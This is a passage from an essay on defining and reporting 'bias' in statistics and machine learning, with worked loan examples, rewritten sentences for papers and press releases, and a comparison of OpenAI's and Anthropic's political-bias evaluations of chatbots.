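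The dispute over "objectivity" in statistics closely parallels the one over "bias". "Unbiased", like "objective", sounds like praise, although an unbiased estimate can have a larger typical error than a biased one. In both disputes, people treat something unavoidable as blameworthy. Error Statistics' *Objectivity in Statistics* (2015) objects that being the product of a human subject is "hardly the same as being subjective". Likewise, needing an inductive bias does not by itself make a learner biased in the sense that would worry a loan applicant.

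But unlike "subjective", "bias" has an exact statistical definition. Burdzy counted 13 interpretations of "subjective" in the philosophy of probability alone. Statisticians could stop using that word without renaming a term in any equation. If they stopped using "bias", they would need a new name for the quantity whose square is added to variance to give mean squared error. Gelman and Hennig themselves keep "bias", and use it both for the statistical quantity and for a threat to impartiality.

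"Subjective" and "bias" also matter to different people. Burdzy cares about the reputation of a method and admits to hurt feelings when people call it subjective. People who complain of bias have often lost a job or a loan. If researchers persuaded everyone to drop the word, these people would lose a familiar way of objecting, a loss that statisticians didn't have to consider. Gelman and Hennig could also find virtues in both subjectivity and objectivity, while a similar defense of "bias" would work for inductive bias but not for prejudice.

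Their proposal also met practical doubts in the published discussion. Christian Robert doubted that new terms would make things clearer for everyday users, and Marc Vandemeulebroecke thought that replacing two notions with seven was a lot to ask of working statisticians. Gelman and Hennig answered that "words matter". They mention that James Berger and colleagues chose the name "reference priors" to avoid "objective", so small changes of this kind do happen. But Burdzy was still asking statisticians to give up "subjective" five years after their paper, so a good case against a common word is evidently not enough to make a whole profession drop it.

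## Defining and reporting bias for different readers

In each sentence, researchers can keep the word "bias", qualify it, as in "inductive bias" or "unwanted bias", or replace it with a description such as "higher error rate for group A". The best choice depends mainly on the readers.

### Keep, qualify or replace

Writers can keep the word "bias" for specialists, because someone reading a proof about estimators knows that it means E[T] − θ, and someone building a neural network knows what a bias term does. Readers from another field can misunderstand it. Waters and Honenberger quote a remark that researchers trained in psychometrics, the science of mental tests, treat "bias" as "practically synonymous with error". Such a reader could easily take an architecture's "strong bias" for a fault.

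For researchers in other fields, an adjective is usually enough to show that "bias" is a technical term they can look up, as in "inductive bias". But different sources use these terms differently. Barr and colleagues find that a technical report from ISO and IEC uses "model bias" for what research papers call "algorithmic bias", and "coverage bias" for what they call "evaluation bias". Most papers also count unfair patterns in the data as "data bias", but the report does not. Emory and Grossman use "statistical bias" much more broadly than statisticians do. Writers should therefore add a one-sentence definition as well as an adjective, especially if the adjective is as vague as "unwanted".

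A description usually serves journalists and officials better than the word "bias". "The method overestimates risk by two percentage points" needs no definition. But each replacement has a drawback. "Offset", which Somerville and Hassol recommended, suggests a constant error, whereas a model's statistical bias can vary between applicants. "Assumption" suggests that somebody made a decision, but nobody designed Delzer and Bender's network to use the background. "Higher error rate for group A" doesn't specify the kind of error. Officials also have to connect the description to laws that use the word "bias", so a report to a regulator might describe the disparity first and then give the legal term.

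### The parts of a full statement

A full statement of bias should follow Waters and Honenberger's advice to name the standard that a system breaks and explain whether breaking it is undesirable. To check a claim of bias, readers also need to know what is biased, in which direction, by how much, and whom it affects.

Take the sentence "The bank's model is biased." The bias could be in the training data, the risk scores, the flags, or the loans the bank grants after looking at the flags. Suppose the writer means the flags. A full statement might then read:

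> The model's flags are biased against group A by the standard of equal false positive rates. The model wrongly flags 20 percent of reliable payers in A as risky, compared with 5 percent in B. Each flag costs the person $1,000, so reliable payers pay an average of $200 extra in A and $50 in B. We think this is unfair because it charges extra to people who would not default.

The bank could accept everything except the last sentence, which is a good reason to keep the judgment separate from the measurements. After giving the full version, a paper can use a short name such as "the false positive gap".

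The choice of standard also needs a reason. Waters and Honenberger suggest matching it to the use. If a government sends every citizen the same emergency payment, each group should receive payments at the same rate. For loans and release before trial, where a mistake can seriously harm someone, they favour comparing error rates. For advertising and recommendations, where they think errors do little harm, they prefer equally accurate predictions for each group. The advice on loans supports the standard in the example above. The advice on advertising is less reliable, since Barr and colleagues mention a Google system that showed men advertisements for well-paid executive jobs more often than it showed them to women.

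Writers get the direction of a bias wrong, even though it may seem too obvious to mention. Li and colleagues write that one census data set contains more women than men, but their table counts 16,192 women and 32,650 men. Readers can catch this error only because the paper includes the numbers. If it had said only that the data were "biased by sex", nobody could have noticed the error.

Giving both rates describes the size of a bias more informatively than giving their ratio. "Four times as likely" could mean 20 percent against 5 percent or 0.4 percent against 0.1 percent, and the second difference would affect far fewer borrowers.

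The final part, whether the bias is undesirable and why, can have more than one answer. Waters and Honenberger imagine a food charity whose rules rank requests by severity of need and then by distance from its stores. A review finds that requests from certain places went to the bottom of the list, however severe the need. The charity broke its own rules, and it may also have treated people unfairly. If the report mentioned only the broken rules, the charity could fix the problem by rewriting them to put those places last.

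In a technical paper, the judgment about an estimator's bias can be brief, but it should be included. Waters and Honenberger point out that bias accepted to reduce variance is useful only as a means to that end. A model with the same variance and less bias would generally be better. They advise researchers to keep looking for one and to try to explain why the more biased model works. A paper that presents its bias as a virtue, without mentioning the reduction in variance, gives readers no reason to look for a less biased model.

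Li and colleagues end their review of 415 papers by recommending that researchers state exactly which type of bias they address, draw their motivation from earlier work on that type, and avoid inventing new names for biases that already have them. If a new definition is necessary, researchers should explain how it differs from the old ones.

The second recommendation would prevent the mismatched introductions that Li and colleagues found. A researcher who wants to stop a bank's model from depending on sex could open the paper with an example of a lender that approved men more often than women.

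The third is harder to follow. Li and colleagues found "minority group bias", "dataset bias" and "bias as underrepresentation" all used for uneven performance across groups, and added a fourth name, "Type I Bias". They explain how it relates to the others, as their own advice requires. But statisticians already call a false positive a "Type I error", so a reader could reasonably guess that Type I bias means a difference in false positives. "Accuracy gap between groups" is a little longer but needs no explanation, provided accuracy is what the researcher measured.

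### Four sentences rewritten

The table takes four sentences that researchers might write about the earlier examples and rewrites each one twice.

| Original | For a paper | For a press release |
|---|---|---|
| We used a biased estimator. | We estimated the variance by dividing the sum of squares by 6. With five normal draws and a true variance of 1, this estimator averages a third too low, but its mean squared error is 0.33, compared with 0.50 for the unbiased estimator. | The method tends to understate how much the results vary, by about a third. The researchers chose it because, with only five measurements, its typical error is smaller than the standard method's. |
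| The architecture has a strong inductive bias. | The learner considers only rules that use at most one of three facts about a borrower. This strong inductive bias leaves 8 of the 256 possible rules, and none of the 8 is right if repayment depends on a combination of facts. | The program assumes that a single fact about a borrower is enough to predict repayment. If that is wrong, it will misjudge some borrowers. |
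| The model is biased against group A. | The false positive rate is 20 percent in group A and 5 percent in group B, although 80 percent of flags are right in both. We consider this gap unfair because each wrong flag costs a reliable payer $1,000. | The bank's program is biased against group A. It wrongly flags one in five of the group's reliable borrowers, compared with one in 20 in group B, and each flag adds $1,000 to the cost of a loan. |
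| We debiased the model. | We equalized the false positive rates at 20 percent by flagging 12 more reliable payers in group B. The share of B's flags that are right fell from 80 to 50 percent, and nothing changed for group A. | The bank's program now wrongly flags reliable borrowers equally often in both groups, because it flags more of them in group B. Nobody in group A is better off. |

Most press releases could leave out the estimator. It belongs in one only if the error affects something readers care about, such as whether the bank has set aside enough money to cover its losses.

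The third press release keeps the word "biased" because its writer means to accuse the bank and gives the facts that support the accusation. Readers who take the word as criticism have therefore understood it correctly. The paper makes the same criticism without the word because its readers may know several definitions of it.

No bank would publish the fourth press release. "We debiased the model" sounds like an achievement, and a journalist who read only that sentence would have no reason to ask how the bank did it.

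### Political bias in chatbots

In late 2025, two of the largest AI companies published measures of political bias in their chatbots. Both had to make choices that are not apparent from the word "bias", and they chose differently.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests ChatGPT with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. Another OpenAI model then scores each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five faults: dismissing the user's political view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without a good reason.

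Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead compares answers to paired prompts. It used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and each pair presents the same task from opposing political viewpoints. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other scores low on "even-handedness". Anthropic separately reported how often models acknowledged opposing perspectives and how often they refused.

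| Part of the statement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What is biased | ChatGPT's written answers, leaving out behaviour tied to web search | Single answers to short prompts, mostly about US politics |
| Reference standard | Objectivity, as described in OpenAI's published rules for its models | Equal depth, engagement and quality for opposing requests |
| Direction | Not part of the score, but results differ by the slant of the prompt | Not part of the score |
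| Amount | A score from 0 to 1 | A percentage |
| Whom it affects | Users, especially those whose views the chatbot dismisses or inflames | Users whose side gets less help |
| Why it is undesirable | People won't trust a chatbot that isn't objective | It fails to respect users' independence and their ability to form their own judgments |

The journalist Benj Edwards (2025) complained in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that OpenAI never defines what it means by "bias", and noted that its test is really about particular behaviours, such as acting as if the chatbot had political opinions. The complaint is partly fair. OpenAI calls its five faults an operational definition, and they are specific enough for another company to test, but they don't share an obvious standard. A chatbot that refused every political question would treat left and right identically,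 yet OpenAI would still count the refusals as bias, though "unhelpful" might be a better word for that fault.

The most important thing missing from both scores is direction. A chatbot that favours Democrats on half the topics and Republicans on the other half would get the same even-handedness score as one that favours Democrats by the same amount on every topic. A statistician would say that only the second has a bias between the parties, while the first is inconsistent. Like mean squared error, the score combines a steady lean with variation that averages out. Anthropic could separate the two by recording which side received the better answer.

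OpenAI reports that strongly charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did. The models could have been amplifying liberal users' views or dismissing them, since both count as faults. Amplifying is the more likely explanation because it was common, while dismissing was rare.

The amounts also need a point of comparison. The two older OpenAI models scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so zero isn't a realistic target. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but it acknowledges that most conversations have nothing to do with politics. Under that estimate, nearly one political answer in 100 could be biased if one answer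 in 100 were political, and nearly one in ten could be if only one answer in 1,000 were political.

In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less biased than its predecessors. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own older models and used a different standard.

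Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, then checked the results with other models. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of the even-handedness judgments, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. This shows that the automated graders are consistent, but two graders with the same leaning would also agree. Graders can also apply the same written definition differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes disagreed with Sonnet 4.5 by calling a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This discrepancy was largest for Llama 4.

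Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) blurred these distinctions for general readers. It said the even-handedness score includes how well a chatbot engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses, but Anthropic had measured both separately from even-handedness. The measures also rank the models differently. Llama 4 came last for even-handedness but was among the four models that most often acknowledged opposing views, while Gemini came first and was not among them. Axios did report Anthropic's admission that political bias has no agreed definition.

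Later publications give fewer definitions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. It explains them with a simple example: a model would score poorly if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence. But it doesn't repeat that the test is mainly about US politics or that another model does the grading. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises to keep ChatGPT's answers "politically neutral" and refers to the 2025 test, but it gives no new scores and doesn't define "neutral". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sensibly lists political even-handedness separately from a benchmark for social stereotypes, so that readers don't mistake a good result on one for a good result on both.

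Other researchers measure political bias against different standards. The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users what slant they perceived, and users overwhelmingly saw popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes OpinionQA, which compares a model's leanings with opinion polls. Suppose 70 percent of the public supports a tax and a chatbot gives equally good arguments for and against it. The chatbot would be even-handed by Anthropic's standard, but its balance might not match the polls, and supporters of the tax might perceive a slant against them.

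Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic looks for similar strength of evidence in both answers, but when the evidence is much stronger on one side, a chatbot that made both cases look equally strong would mislead its users. Anthropic also lists factual accuracy among its aims, so a full report on political bias would have to give results for both accuracy and even-handedness.

Combining bias with other failures in a single figure is worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error, but readers can't tell from the combined figure whether the other failures were mostly bias or mostly poor sources. The 90 percent figure therefore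 doesn't contradict Anthropic's 95 percent, though a reader who saw both in the news would probably think it did.

### How good definitions go wrong

Li and colleagues found that papers often use "bias" vaguely in the title, abstract and introduction, and that the type of bias may become clear only in the problem statement or the experiments. Many people read only the abstract, so they miss the definition. Instead of writing in the abstract that a method "reduces gender bias", researchers should name the measured quantity, for example "reduces the accuracy gap between women and men".

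Writers also abandon definitions partway through. They might define bias as a difference in false positive rates, report that they have equalized the rates, and conclude that the model is now "fair" or "unbiased" and safe to use. By then the reader has probably gone back to the everyday meaning. The simplest way to catch this is to search the finished text for "bias", "biased" and "unbiased" and substitute the definition each time. Any sentence that becomes false or absurd needs rewriting.

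"Debiased" invites the same mistake because it suggests that no bias remains. In one experiment, Li and colleagues balanced census records so that each income level had equal numbers of women and men, then trained a network on them. The network still predicted income correctly for about 85 percent of women but only 78 percent of men. A company that balanced its data this way could truthfully say it had "debiased the data", though its model would still fail a test of equal accuracy. Researchers who claim to have reduced bias should name the measure they used, give its value before and after, and list the other measures they checked, including any that got worse.

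The opposite fault is to describe an injustice in neutral terms. The university whose own racism had held some students back could accurately report that its admissions model "reflects demographic differences in completion rates". A full statement would make the problem much harder to miss by adding that the model predicts less success for applicants from certain minorities, that they may lose a place as a result, and that the university helped cause the difference. A writer who has no opinion on whether this is wrong should say that the question is open, since readers may take silence for approval.

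### Do definitions help lay readers?

Experiments on jargon suggest that defining a term helps less than researchers tend to assume. In *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (Shulman, Dixon and colleagues, 2020), 650 adults read short texts about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some texts used technical terms and others used everyday language. A technical version described a robot's "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the everyday version described its movements as more precise and less shaky. Some readers of the technical versions could see a definition by moving the cursor over a term.

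People who read texts with jargon found them harder and reported less interest in science and less confidence in their own knowledge of it. Defining the terms made almost no difference.

A later experiment by Shulman, Bullock and Riggs (2021) suggests that jargon is less of an obstacle when readers are motivated. Jargon made texts about flood risk and emergency policy harder to process but did not have the same effect in texts about COVID-19, which was then an urgent concern for nearly everyone. An applicant a bank has just refused may likewise work through a technical explanation that a newspaper reader would skip.

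These results support replacing "bias" for general readers rather than defining it, but only indirectly. "Motion scaling" is obviously jargon, but readers may misread "bias" without finding the sentence difficult. The experiments mostly recorded how readers felt about the texts, which wouldn't reveal that kind of mistake. A definition might help more with "bias" than with obvious jargon, because it would alert readers to a meaning they hadn't suspected, or less, because the everyday meaning is so strong.

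A writer can check with little effort whether readers understand a sentence about bias by using a read-back test, much as doctors ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words. The writer shows the sentence to a few people who resemble the intended readers and had no part in the work, then takes it away and asks them what the system does, whom it affects, and whether they think anyone has done something wrong. Asking whether the sentence is clear doesn't help because people who have misunderstood it will often say yes. The writer then compares the answers with each part of the full statement, rewrites whatever people got wrong, and tries the new version on different people.

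Testing a sentence on five readers will usually expose a common misreading. If one reader in three would take a remark about an average as an accusation, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of the five will misread it that way. If only one in ten would, the chance falls to 41 percent, so the sentence may still be misread even if all five understand it. For a press release about a bank with thousands of borrowers, it would be worth asking twenty readers, which raises the chance of catching the rarer misreading to 88 percent.
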